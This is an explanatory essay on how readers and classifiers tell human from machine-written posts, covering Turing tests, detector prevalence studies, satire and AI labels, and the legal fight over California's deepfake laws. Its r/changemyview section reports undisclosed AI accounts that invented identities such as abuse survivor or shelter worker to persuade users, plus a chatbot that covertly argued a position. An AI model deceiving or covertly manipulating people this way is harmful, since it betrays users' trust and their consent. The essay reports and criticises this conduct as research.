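Some interrogators took jokes as a sign of a person, and others chose "machine" because the witness lacked wit. They disagreed about rudeness, which some thought showed that a witness was human, while others thought a witness was too rude or defensive to be a person. In 2023, interrogators mentioned humour both when they correctly judged people to be human and when a model had fooled them. An informal tone was a worse guide, because they often cited it when they mistook a model for a person but rarely when they correctly identified a person. The opposite was true of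 a believable life story.

Counts of these reasons are only approximate. In the 2024 study, two evaluators independently labelled the same 100 games, and on average one identified only about half of the reasons that the other did. "He seems funny and relaxed" could count as humour, personality or tone, depending on the reader.

A few human witnesses in the 2023 study pretended to be machines. Some interrogators recognised the pretence and gave it as a reason for judging them human, so a joke can sometimes reveal a person. But GPT-4 had instructions to find the situation funny, and it could have made the same joke.

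The clearest case of this mistake is ELIZA, which some interrogators in the 2026 study chose over a real person because "they were sarcastic" or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA can't be sarcastic, because it has no model of the conversation and only matches patterns in what people type. Its replies were unhelpful and slightly off the point, and these interrogators took them as signs of a human attitude. These are a few quoted examples, and ELIZA lost most of its games, but they show that readers can imagine irony in a text and be misled about who wrote it.

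Jones and Bergen explain how a machine can seem more human than a person. Interrogators can't measure humanness directly, so they compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like. A witness can win by matching what interrogators expect of people or by defying what they expect of machines. GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a nineteen-year-old who used slang, while the human witnesses were mostly being themselves. Some of them might have done better if they had played a similar character.

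Expectations vary between places as well as over time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finland. Some judges relied on slang and colloquial language, while others considered the witness's sense of self, its situation or technical signs. If people come to expect sarcasm from bots, they will stop treating it as a sign of a person, whether or not it is one.

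### Imitating replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

Chats differ from social media posts, and witnesses in a Turing test try hard to seem human. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) studied real social media replies in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They took 20 replies from each of 250 users of X and 492 users of a political forum on Reddit, and from 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. Nine models then wrote one-sentence replies to social media messages, imitating the style of the people who had actually replied.

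In the standard version, the prompt included a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from 100 of that user's earlier replies. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and machine-written replies. It classified at least 85% of new replies correctly for every model and every site imitated. Replies in the style of X were the hardest to recognise.

The researchers trained another program on features that people can interpret. A toxicity score, which estimates how rude or abusive a text is, was among the most useful features on all three sites and for nearly all the models. The numbers of hashtags and emojis also helped on X, while the length of replies and words mattered more on Reddit. In a separate analysis of vocabulary, people and models differed in emotional tone, including in how often they used words connected with optimism, affection and positive emotion.

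These results fit the idea that models have trouble reproducing the harsher or more emotional side of online conversation. Importance scores only show that a feature helps separate the two groups, not which group has more of it, but training models to be polite would probably make them less abusive. Base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, were generally the hardest to detect.

Toxicity and emotional tone aren't the same as irony, since an insult can be sincere and a sarcastic remark may contain no rude words. Programs that count positive words would probably treat "Brilliant job!" as praise even when somebody says it about a burnt cake. Pagan and colleagues didn't measure how often people and models were sarcastic, so their study can't show whether sarcasm distinguishes the two.

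A reader may not notice these differences, even though the classifier can detect them. The classifier was trained on labelled replies to the same kinds of messages by the same models, while a reader of X has no such collection and rarely finds out whether a guess was right. The classifier can also combine many small statistical differences. If people used a slightly different number of words on average and were slightly ruder, a program could use both differences, although neither would stand out in any one reply. Pagan and colleagues note that machine-written social media conversations have passed tests with human judges.

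People and classifiers can respond differently to the same kind of change. Giving models a persona made them far more convincing to Jones and Bergen's interrogators, but describing the user in the prompt didn't make replies harder for Pagan and colleagues' classifier to detect, and sometimes made them easier. Fine-tuning didn't fool the classifier either, while Dawkins and colleagues found that readers could hardly tell that tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o were machine-written. The studies used different models and personas, which limits the comparison, but their results are still a good reason not to treat a classifier's accuracy as an estimate of a reader's.

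Replies also became somewhat harder to detect when the researchers showed a model examples of the user's writing, and when they had it write 20 versions of each reply and kept the one that seemed least machine-like. Classifiers still recognised machine-written replies with 70% to 80% accuracy. The less detectable replies tended to differ more in meaning from what the real user had written.

Eight of the nine models were small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and the largest had 70 billion. The Llama model in the three-party Turing test had 405 billion. Pagan and colleagues found that greater size didn't make replies more human, but they tested only one larger model, and it was much weaker than the best models of 2026. Anyone can download all nine and run them cheaply, so the results may still be relevant to someone operating many fake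 accounts.

### How much a sarcastic post should change a reader's mind

Nobody has measured how often people and models write sarcastic posts under ordinary conditions, so the figures in this example are invented. If 10% of human posts and 2% of machine-written posts were sarcastic, and half of all posts were machine-written, a sarcastic post would have an 83% chance of being human. This assumes that the reader can recognise sarcasm perfectly.

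Real readers miss some sarcasm and imagine some. Suppose they recognise 80% of sarcastic posts and also see sarcasm in 5% of sincere ones. Here is what they would find in 1,000 posts of each kind:

| | 1,000 human posts | 1,000 machine-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic posts | 100 | 20 |
| Sarcastic posts that readers recognise | 80 | 16 |
| Sincere posts that readers take for sarcasm | 45 | 49 |
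| Posts that seem sarcastic | 125 (12.5%) | 65 (6.5%) |

Posts that seem sarcastic are only about 1.9 times as common among the human posts as among the machine-written ones. The ratio falls from 5 to 1.9 because most posts are sincere, so misreading even a small share of them as sarcastic produces many mistakes. Of the 65 machine-written posts that seem sarcastic, 49 are sincere. A reader who started with a 50% chance that a person wrote a post should raise it to 66% if the post seems sarcastic.

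The readers of the *iSarcasm* tweets did worse, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 13%. At those rates, 18.7% of human posts and 14.1% of machine-written posts would seem sarcastic, a ratio of 1.3. If a post seemed sarcastic, the chance that a person wrote it would rise from 50% to only 57%.

The absence of sarcasm is even less informative. In the table, 87.5% of human posts and 93.5% of machine-written posts seem sincere. A machine-written post is therefore only 1.07 times as likely as a human one to seem sincere, so it would be unfair to suspect someone of using a chatbot because she doesn't joke.

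The original ratio of 5 also depends on few people asking models for sarcasm. Suppose 8% of machine-written posts come from people who asked for sarcasm and got it, and 2% of the rest are sarcastic anyway. Almost 10% of machine-written posts will then be sarcastic, compared with 10% of human posts, and sarcasm will barely help to tell them apart. If more people than that ask for sarcasm, it becomes a sign that a machine wrote the post.

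The calculation assumes that readers mistake sincere machine-written posts for sarcasm no more often than sincere human ones. That may be wrong, since clichés can look like parody. If readers saw sarcasm in 11% of sincere machine-written posts but only 5% of sincere human ones, posts that seemed sarcastic would be equally common among human and machine-written posts. The post about the cancelled flight could easily cause this mistake. A reader might decide that nobody could write it in earnest and take it as a joke, and therefore as proof of a human author, when a model wrote it from a plain request.

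Some ironic posts are better evidence of a human author than others. A remark that makes sense only to people who followed yesterday's argument in the thread is harder to produce without reading the thread, so it probably rules out an automated account that posts the same kind of text everywhere. It doesn't rule out an account whose model reads each thread before replying, or a person who pasted the argument into a chatbot and asked for a witty answer.

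### An experiment that would test irony directly

To find out whether irony helps readers identify a human author, researchers would have to vary intent and authorship independently. People and models would each write sincere and ironic posts about the same events. Readers who didn't know the source would then judge whether each post was sincere or ironic and whether a person or a machine had written it.

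Many things other than irony could give the answer away, so all the posts should be about equally long, and none should contain a tone marker such as "/s". The human writers should say which of their own posts were sincere, as the contributors to *iSarcasm* did. The instructions would determine the intent of the machine-written posts, but someone would have to check that a model asked for irony had produced it. Some of these posts should come from requests that don't mention tone, since people probably use chatbots that way most often. Half the readers should answer the question about authorship first, in case thinking about irony changes their view of who wrote the post.

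Researchers would also need many different posts. The LinkedIn experiment used only six human originals, and one unusually funny or awkward post can distort a result based on so few. The *iSarcasm* tweets could supply human posts, because people wrote them before ChatGPT existed. However, they may be in models' training data, and some refer to events that today's readers have forgotten, so collecting new posts under supervision would be better.

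Suppose readers call 60% of sincere human posts and 50% of sincere machine-written posts human. These invented figures show two possible results for the ironic posts:

| Posts that readers call human | Irony only builds trust | Irony helps readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, written by a person | 60% | 60% |
| Sincere, written by a model | 50% | 50% |
| Ironic, written by a person | 75% | 75% |
| Ironic, written by a model | 65% | 40% |

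In the middle column, irony makes readers 15 points more likely to choose "human", whoever wrote the post. Irony feels like useful evidence to them, but it doesn't help them tell people from models. In the last column, irony makes readers more likely to choose "human" for posts by people and less likely to for posts by models, so the gap between the two grows from 10 points to 35. An experiment that included only human irony couldn't distinguish these two cases, because readers call 75% of it human in both.

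The researchers would need about 800 independent judgements of each kind of post to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap. In practice they would need more, because each reader would judge several posts and each post would have several readers. An online study could easily collect that many, since Jakesch and colleagues recruited 4,600 people for their experiments on profiles.

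*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) collected answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5, then had both people and models judge who had written them. This design varies the author and the judge, whereas testing irony requires both sincere and ironic texts from people and from models.

The crossed experiment would also provide measured values for some of the invented figures in the calculation. It would measure how often readers recognise irony by people and by models, and how often they mistakenly see it in sincere posts by each. It couldn't measure how common irony is in real posts, because the researchers would decide how many ironic posts to include. For that, they would need a random sample of posts whose writers had reported whether they were being ironic and whether they had used a model. They would also need records of chatbot conversations to estimate how often people ask for sarcasm. Joos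 and colleagues found only 53 clear requests to rewrite a social media post in their huge collection of conversations, so even a collection that large may contain too few requests for sarcasm to give a reliable rate.

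## What does unlabelled machine-written text do to online discussion?

A reader who suspects that a model wrote a post is more likely to be right on a site where machine-written posts are common. Researchers have measured how common these posts are much more thoroughly than how often people or models write sarcasm, but every large count relies on detection software and so includes its mistakes.

### How common machine-written posts are

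The broadest figures for social media come from a browser extension made by Pangram, the company behind one of the detectors in Epoch AI's tests. The extension checks posts as people scroll past them. Users who agreed to share their results came across just over a million different posts between April and June 2026. The extension ignored anything under 50 words, which gives the detector too little text to judge. The Decoder lists the share of posts that it classified as entirely machine-written:

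| Site | 50 to 250 words | More than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the true rates of machine-written text are higher than the measured rates, because people who install a detector are more likely to block accounts that post such text. But people whose feeds are full of it also have more reason to install a detector, so the measured rates could be too high or too low.

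An average for a whole site can hide differences between posts and replies. According to PPC Land, Pangram classified 11.6% of Reddit's top-level posts as machine-written but 98.1% of the replies as human.

False alarms matter most where few posts are flagged. Pangram says its detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, but Epoch AI's test could only rule out false-alarm rates above about 0.6%. At 0.6%, false alarms could account for almost a third of the Reddit replies that weren't classified as human, but they would hardly affect the figure for LinkedIn. Verdicts that a text is partly machine-written are less reliable. Pangram put 23% of the long articles on X in this mixed category, on top of the 24% it classified as entirely machine-written. When *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT, both very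 rarely labelled one "AI", but they made many more mistakes when "mixed" verdicts were also counted.

Readers in the LinkedIn experiment were 1.9 times as likely to suspect a post of being machine-written when it was than when it wasn't. If that ratio held everywhere, readers' suspicions would be right 57% of the time for long LinkedIn posts and less than 4% of the time for Reddit replies.

Earlier estimates for Reddit are lower, partly because the researchers chose a method that misses many machine-written comments. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (*Machines in the Crowd?*, 2025) studied 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if it had at least 250 tokens and the detector's confidence reached 99%. The highest monthly share was 8.5%, on a forum for teenagers in February 2023, while r/politics never went above 1.3%. The teenagers' forum had high rates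 throughout the study period, which began almost a year before ChatGPT came out, so people may have written some of the comments counted there.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares the overall spread of detector scores in 2021–22 and 2024–25 instead of labelling individual posts. It estimates that the share of machine-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in one group of forums than in a control group. This method can show where machine-written text grew faster, but not how much of it there is.

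Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages contained machine-written or AI-edited text by August 2026. They corrected for their detectors' false alarms, using pages from before 2022, and for the text their detectors missed, using texts of known origin. The Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship in only 10% of pages from July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but it studied only English pages and reported what a single detector flagged, without correcting for such errors. Little can be inferred from either figure about social media, where people write most of the text for each other.

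### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply shifts their view, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to post replies there. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system that randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply, had models write 16 candidates, and had another model choose the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

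| Kind of reply | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model guessed them from earlier posts | 18% |
| Community style | The post, and training on comments that had earned deltas before | 9% |
| Ordinary human replies | – | 3% |

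Guessing personal details about strangers made no detectable difference, since the gap between 17% and 18% is well within the margin of error. The model that had learned the forum's own style did worst.

The comparison with people is less clear, because the human figure covers everyone who replied, however carelessly, while the system posted only the best of 16 attempts. The researchers partly answer this objection by comparing the accounts with individual users who had commented at least 30 times. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of those users. The results also leave out 583 of the 1,061 posts that received a reply, because those posts later disappeared from the forum. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%.

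Unlike honest people, the accounts could also invent whatever life story suited the argument. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a man who had been abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or an experience, and 65% appealed to personal experience. The experiment therefore can't show how persuasive the models' arguments would have been without the lies.

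According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reader who suspects a bot can move on without comment, and the forum's rules may have discouraged people from voicing suspicion. When the moderators disclosed the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop users from discussing the fake accounts. Reddit had also removed many of the accounts by then, and only 13 of the 34 that Jaidka and Ahmed mention were still active. Something about the removed accounts had attracted attention, though not necessarily the suspicion that a model was writing the comments.

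### Was the experiment justified?

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The CMV Mod Team informed the forum's users the following month in *META* (2025). The researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that the study would have been impossible if people had known.

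The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anybody. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics commission, which had authorised different ones.

The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter checks, including coordination with communities before such studies. But it considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". 404 Media reported that Reddit was making formal legal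 demands against the researchers, who then abandoned plans to publish.

The researchers had a point about realism, since people who rate downloaded arguments know they are in a study and may respond differently from people defending an opinion to strangers. But checking comments for harmful content is a poor safeguard if the reviewer approves one in which a program falsely claims to have survived abuse. Anyone who replied with a real experience of their own would have unknowingly confided in a program.

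Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum can still serve its purpose if users no longer trust that they are talking to people. That harm is plausible but unmeasured. Showing it would require comparing how many people posted, replied and awarded deltas before and after the disclosure, preferably with a similar forum as a control.

Deltas are also an uncertain measure of persuasion. Users of r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side, and a delta doesn't show that they still hold the new view a week later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested people who hadn't asked for a debate. For eight weeks, participants used either an ordinary chatbot or one that covertly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The hidden arguments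 shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them ten times as far. The experiment covered one issue and private chats rather than public threads, but it suggests that covert persuasion is much less effective when people are busy with something else.

### An invented illness on Facebook

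The researchers behind the Zurich accounts wanted to change people's minds, but some posts have no purpose beyond getting attention. In *Lies for Clicks*, Starbird (2026), who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, describes a post that appeared in her Facebook feed in October. The post, from a page with 12,000 followers, said that an 83-year-old former coach of the Atlanta Dream, a women's basketball team, had dementia. Starbird found no evidence for this anywhere else.

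The post quoted the coach's "sister" as saying that the coach had once played for the team, was far too young for dementia, and had probably developed it because of head injuries from football. The coach had never played for the team, and hardly any American women her age played organised football. Starbird thinks the quotation mixes up two kinds of machine-written story, one about footballers with brain injuries and one about basketball.

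Whoever runs the page only needed people to react to the post, and may never have read the quotation in it. The post is neither a joke nor a sincere mistake, though a reader who noticed the football injuries might reasonably take it for a parody of sentimental sports news. Asking whether the writer meant it is right for the post on the cancelled flight, but doesn't help here. Starbird caught the lie by checking the details against what she knew about the coach.

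The post had only 25 reactions, one comment and three shares when she saw it, but a Google search for the coach's name and "dementia" produced an AI summary that repeated the claim and linked to the post. Starbird's team has found many similar posts about women's basketball, but a single example can't show how many people believe them.

People who use AI for ordinary posts also get more attention. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 by how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited them, then compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, a fully machine-written post would get about 16% more than a fully human one.

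Readers don't seem to have preferred the machine's style, though. The posts with higher AI scores were longer, contained fewer links and more often asked for comments or shares. Once the researchers accounted for these and a few other features, the AI score made almost no difference to overall engagement. Authors may also use AI for the posts they care about most, which might have done well anyway. Still, readers who complain about machine-written posts evidently engage with them almost as much as with other posts, so an author who looks only at engagement has little reason to stop using AI.

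### Calling a book machine-written

Unlabelled machine-written text also affects how people read everything else. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, used a language model to score 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books for whether the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%). A third of the critical reviews of books about generative AI made the accusation, compared with under 6% in every other category, of which gardening had the highest share.

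Two of the 38 turned out not to mention AI authorship at all. The other 36 gave these main reasons:

| Main reason | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Writing style, such as dashes and repetitive sentences | 8 |
| No reason given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible traces, such as AI-made pictures or chatbot formatting | 4 |
| An author who didn't seem to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
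| A style unlike the author's earlier books | 1 |

Some of these reasons are much better than others. One reviewer of a herbal guide said that the author didn't exist and that the photographs showed the wrong plants. Other people can check both claims. Calling a book shallow doesn't show that a machine wrote it, because people wrote shallow books long before ChatGPT. At least two of the 36 accusations are wrong, because they concern books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The number of other mistakes is unknown, because most of the books are recent enough for AI to have been involved.

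Dibia suggests giving more weight to accusations when several reviewers make them independently and cite concrete evidence. Eight books had at least two accusers, but only four of those cases included evidence such as a missing author or AI-made pictures. Agreement alone isn't enough, because reviewers can share the same mistaken idea of how a machine writes. Four reviewers accused one guide to a computer security exam, but such guides have to follow a published syllabus, so they tend to be formulaic whoever writes them.

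The accusations had no visible effect on the books' sales rank. This doesn't show that the accusations are harmless, because the study included only bestsellers and so would have left out any book whose sales had collapsed after such reviews.

### False accusations

People looking for AI-generated content may accuse too many humans. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, users try to judge whether pictures and videos are real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that, in 285 cases where the answer was known, they caught 80% of the AI items (missing 24) but wrongly flagged a third of the real ones (55). Readers in most of the text experiments made the opposite mistake and said "human" too often. The difference may be due to the medium, but people who visit a forum for spotting AI also expect to find it.

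Autistic writers may be more likely than others to have their posts mistaken for machine-written text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The difference is four posts per thousand, and some of the flags may have been correct, because the collection included posts from after language models became available. The detector was built for GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current software, and it doesn't measure how often human readers accuse autistic people of using AI.

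People accused of using AI have difficulty proving their innocence. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes digital art commission communities where accused artists have to draw on a livestream, sometimes with a bet on the outcome. The test works best against people who can't draw well, since a skilled artist who did use AI could still produce something similar on camera. One artist was abused online after being accused and reported it to the police, who opened a case for insult. Some participants still thought public scrutiny did more good than harm, because it made secret AI use riskier.

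A writer could try something similar, but writing a good paragraph on camera only shows that she can write one, not that she wrote last week's post.

### Changing how people write

Accusing someone of posting AI writing can also be a way of telling them how to write. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) studied how people identify AI writing in two communities with different expectations. It found that suspicion often comes from a mismatch between a text and its setting, rather than from a fixed list of features. Enthusiasm, for example, looks suspicious in an encyclopedia, where readers expect neutral prose. Survey respondents saw calling something AI as an attempt to police the other person's behaviour.

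Wikipedia's editors have collected their observations in an essay called *Signs of AI writing*. Humanizer, an add-on for AI agents, turns that essay into a list of patterns for the agent to remove. By November 2026, more than 63,400 users of the software site GitHub had bookmarked Humanizer with a star. So the people who use AI most deliberately can avoid the listed signs, while a person whose writing has always had them may not know about the list.

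In forum discussions, some writers say they have given up the em dash, which they used to like, because readers now associate it with chatbots. Others refuse to drop a habit they had long before ChatGPT. One writer complained that chatbots have spoiled several good constructions, including lists of three. These remarks show that some people have changed their style on purpose, but not how many. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people over several years and separate those who avoid chatbot style from those who have started using chatbots.

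### Does it matter who wrote it?

Forum users who avoid machine-written posts mostly object that the posts take too little effort to write. Writing clearly about something used to require at least some understanding of it, and muddled ideas usually produced muddled prose. A model can express a muddled idea in clean sentences, with headings and references, so a reader may need ten minutes to notice confusion that bad grammar would once have revealed in ten seconds. The time it took to write a long post also limited how many bad ones anybody could publish. Since there is far more to read than anyone has time for, a reader loses very little by skipping a good post by mistake.

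Their opponents say that a text should be judged on its merits. A parent with half an hour to spare, or a researcher writing in a second language, may have a good idea and need help expressing it. If readers dismiss anything that sounds like a chatbot, these people will stop contributing. One forum user, whose AI-assisted post had been criticised for sounding like a chatbot, accepted that readers might use style to decide what to read. But he argued that once they have read a post, they shouldn't judge a flaw more harshly because a model produced the wording.

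Another user replied that an ugly typeface might put you off an essay, but once you have read the essay carefully, you learn nothing more from the typeface. If you know that a scientist has invented data before, though, you should still doubt her new paper after reading it carefully, because you can't see from the page whether the data are real. The disagreement is about whether AI use is more like the typeface or the scientist's record of inventing data.

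The effect probably depends on what readers have to take on trust. A mathematical proof or an argument from shared premises contains most of what a reader needs to judge it, so the author matters little. A claim to have worked at a domestic violence shelter is worthless if no such person exists. The flight post is in between, since readers can judge its lesson about comfort on its merits but have to trust the author about the night on the airport floor.

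The evidence both sides rely on also has a problem. Someone who believes that AI prose is always bad will recognise the bad examples and mistake the good ones for human writing, so nothing she reads will change her mind. Blind comparisons avoid this problem, and in them readers quite often prefer the machine's version, as the specialists' preferences in nine languages showed.

In March 2025, the moderators of LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, published a policy meant to address both concerns. They allowed writers to use a model as an assistant if they added significant value of their own and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they asked writers to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. The policy was meant to restore the effort that polished text no longer proves. But moderators can't see how long anyone spent, and with only a few minutes for each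 new member's post, they still have to judge it largely by style, which is easy to change.

### When readers doubt both the words and the author

Readers may now mistake a sincere human post for a joke or for a machine's work. In the earlier experiments, readers mistook 13% of sincere tweets for sarcasm and suspected AI in 22% of human LinkedIn posts. If both rates applied to one post and the mistakes were independent, only about two-thirds of readers would accept it as sincere and human. People scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious, since nobody has asked them to look for sarcasm or AI. But some posts may be prone to both mistakes. Clichés can look like parody to one reader and like a chatbot's writing to another, so both might doubt the stranded traveller.

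The same doubts help people who want to disown their posts. They can now say "a chatbot wrote it" as well as "I was joking". But even if a chatbot did write a post, the person who published it may have agreed with it. If she read the text first and posted it under her own name, readers can fairly treat it as hers. How often people disown posts this way is unknown.

People also pretend to be machines. After Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where AI agents talk to each other, journalists reported that people were posing as agents there. A strange or alarming post could therefore be a model's own output, something its owner told it to write, or a person's joke about what such a model might say. Readers had to rule out a human author before taking a post as evidence of how AI agents behave.

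## Do labels for satire and for AI-written text help?

A label can spare readers some of this guesswork, but only if it covers what they want to know. A "satire" label means that the poster doesn't want readers to take the words literally, but it doesn't show who or what wrote them. An "AI-generated" label identifies where the text came from, but not whether anybody means it. A fact-checker's warning concerns whether a claim is true, and a false claim can be a joke, a lie or a mistake.

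A comedian who publishes a parody written by a chatbot could truthfully label it both "satire" and "AI-generated". If the stranded traveller agrees with the post a chatbot wrote for her, she could truthfully label it only "AI-generated", and that label is no reason to doubt that she means it.

### Satire labels and fact-check warnings

Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen, who also worked on the survey of beliefs that began as satire, tested labels on inaccurate Facebook posts. One label identified a post as humour, based on how its source described itself, and the others were warnings from fact-checkers or other users. Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019) reports that people in the two studies were more likely to see the posts as false when a label called them humorous than when fact-checkers or other users had flagged them.

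One plausible reason is that readers have to trust a stranger over a source they may like when they accept a fact-check warning, whereas a humour label comes from the source itself and explains why it published something untrue. A reader who believed the post can then change her mind without concluding that her own side lied to her.

Since the posts were all inaccurate, a label that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. To rule this out, researchers would also have to put the label on true posts. A humour label can't replace fact-checking, because it is accurate only when the post is a joke. The invented story about the basketball coach's dementia was not a joke, and labelling it satire would only have given the page's owner an excuse.

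### Does a label spoil the joke?

Satirists object that a label reveals that a post is satire before readers can work it out themselves. Someone who sees "satire" above the airport post never wonders whether the traveller is serious, and wondering may be most of the fun. The objection became a legal argument in California.

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a video that mocked Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, with AI-generated narration in her voice. He labelled it as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Governor Gavin Newsom nevertheless wrote that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). In September he signed two laws on election deepfakes.

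One of them, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" audio or video about an election sue the person who distributed it. Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a notice that the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", which disclosed both its intent and its origin. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Humor Wins* (2025), by lawyers for the *Babylon Bee*, adds that the notice's lettering had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the post.

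Kohls, the *Bee* and a lawyer who posts about politics challenged the law, and Judge John Mendez ruled for them in August 2025. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) accepts that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content has to use the least restrictive means, and California hadn't shown that fact-checking, counter-speech or existing laws against defamation would fail. The law was also one-sided, since it punished deceptive material that might harm a candidate but not material that might help one.

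The state replied that satirists had nothing to fear, because parody doesn't pretend to be an authentic recording. Mendez rejected this because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real. His reasoning relies only on the weak form of Poe's law, that some people will be fooled. The state's lawyer wouldn't say at the hearing whether the law covered the Harris video, which helped persuade Mendez that the law was too vague.

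Mendez also found that the notice would often take up the whole screen, and concluded that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". When California offered to drop the rule about letter size, he answered that if only the labelling rule survived, it would single out satire, while media made to deceive would need no label.

The order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the people who sued. The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deceptive election content. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Mendez entered judgment against it on the same day because it conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the plaintiffs defended the ruling on AB 2655 in a March 2026 brief. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*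 that a federal judge in Montana also ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new state law on election deepfakes.

None of these rulings prevents a satirist from choosing to add a label, and a judge's opinion about comedy is not a measurement of how funny people find a labelled joke. The closest evidence is from Joshi's experiment, which concerned the origin of jokes rather than their intent. People rated a model's jokes lower when they knew where the jokes came from. A similar experiment could show people the same satirical post with a label above it, a label below it or no label, then ask how funny it was and whether they believed it. If a label below the post prevented most misunderstandings without making the post much less funny, satirists would have little reason to object to it.

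### AI labels and persuasion

People who worry about machine-written propaganda hope that labelling it will make readers more resistant. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as importing prescription drugs or letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies that most people hadn't thought much about, to give the messages a good chance of changing minds.

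One randomly chosen group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made little difference:

| Comparison | Difference in support after reading | 95% confidence interval |
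|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to +0.80 |

Most participants noticed the labels. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed that a model had written the message, and 89.3% of the human-label group believed that a person had. But the labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

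The comparison with no label matters most for policy, because human writing would normally carry no label. The confidence interval suggests that the AI label removed less than a fifth of the message's effect, if it removed any. The comparison with the human-expert label is less certain. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who hadn't believed the label, the AI-labeled message scored 1.82 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, but the difference remained significant after correcting for their number.

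The label in this experiment described the model as an expert, and a plain "AI-generated" label might have had a different effect. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors in the messages, so a reader who ignored the label and judged the argument on its merits wasn't making a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether a label would protect people from machine-written lies.

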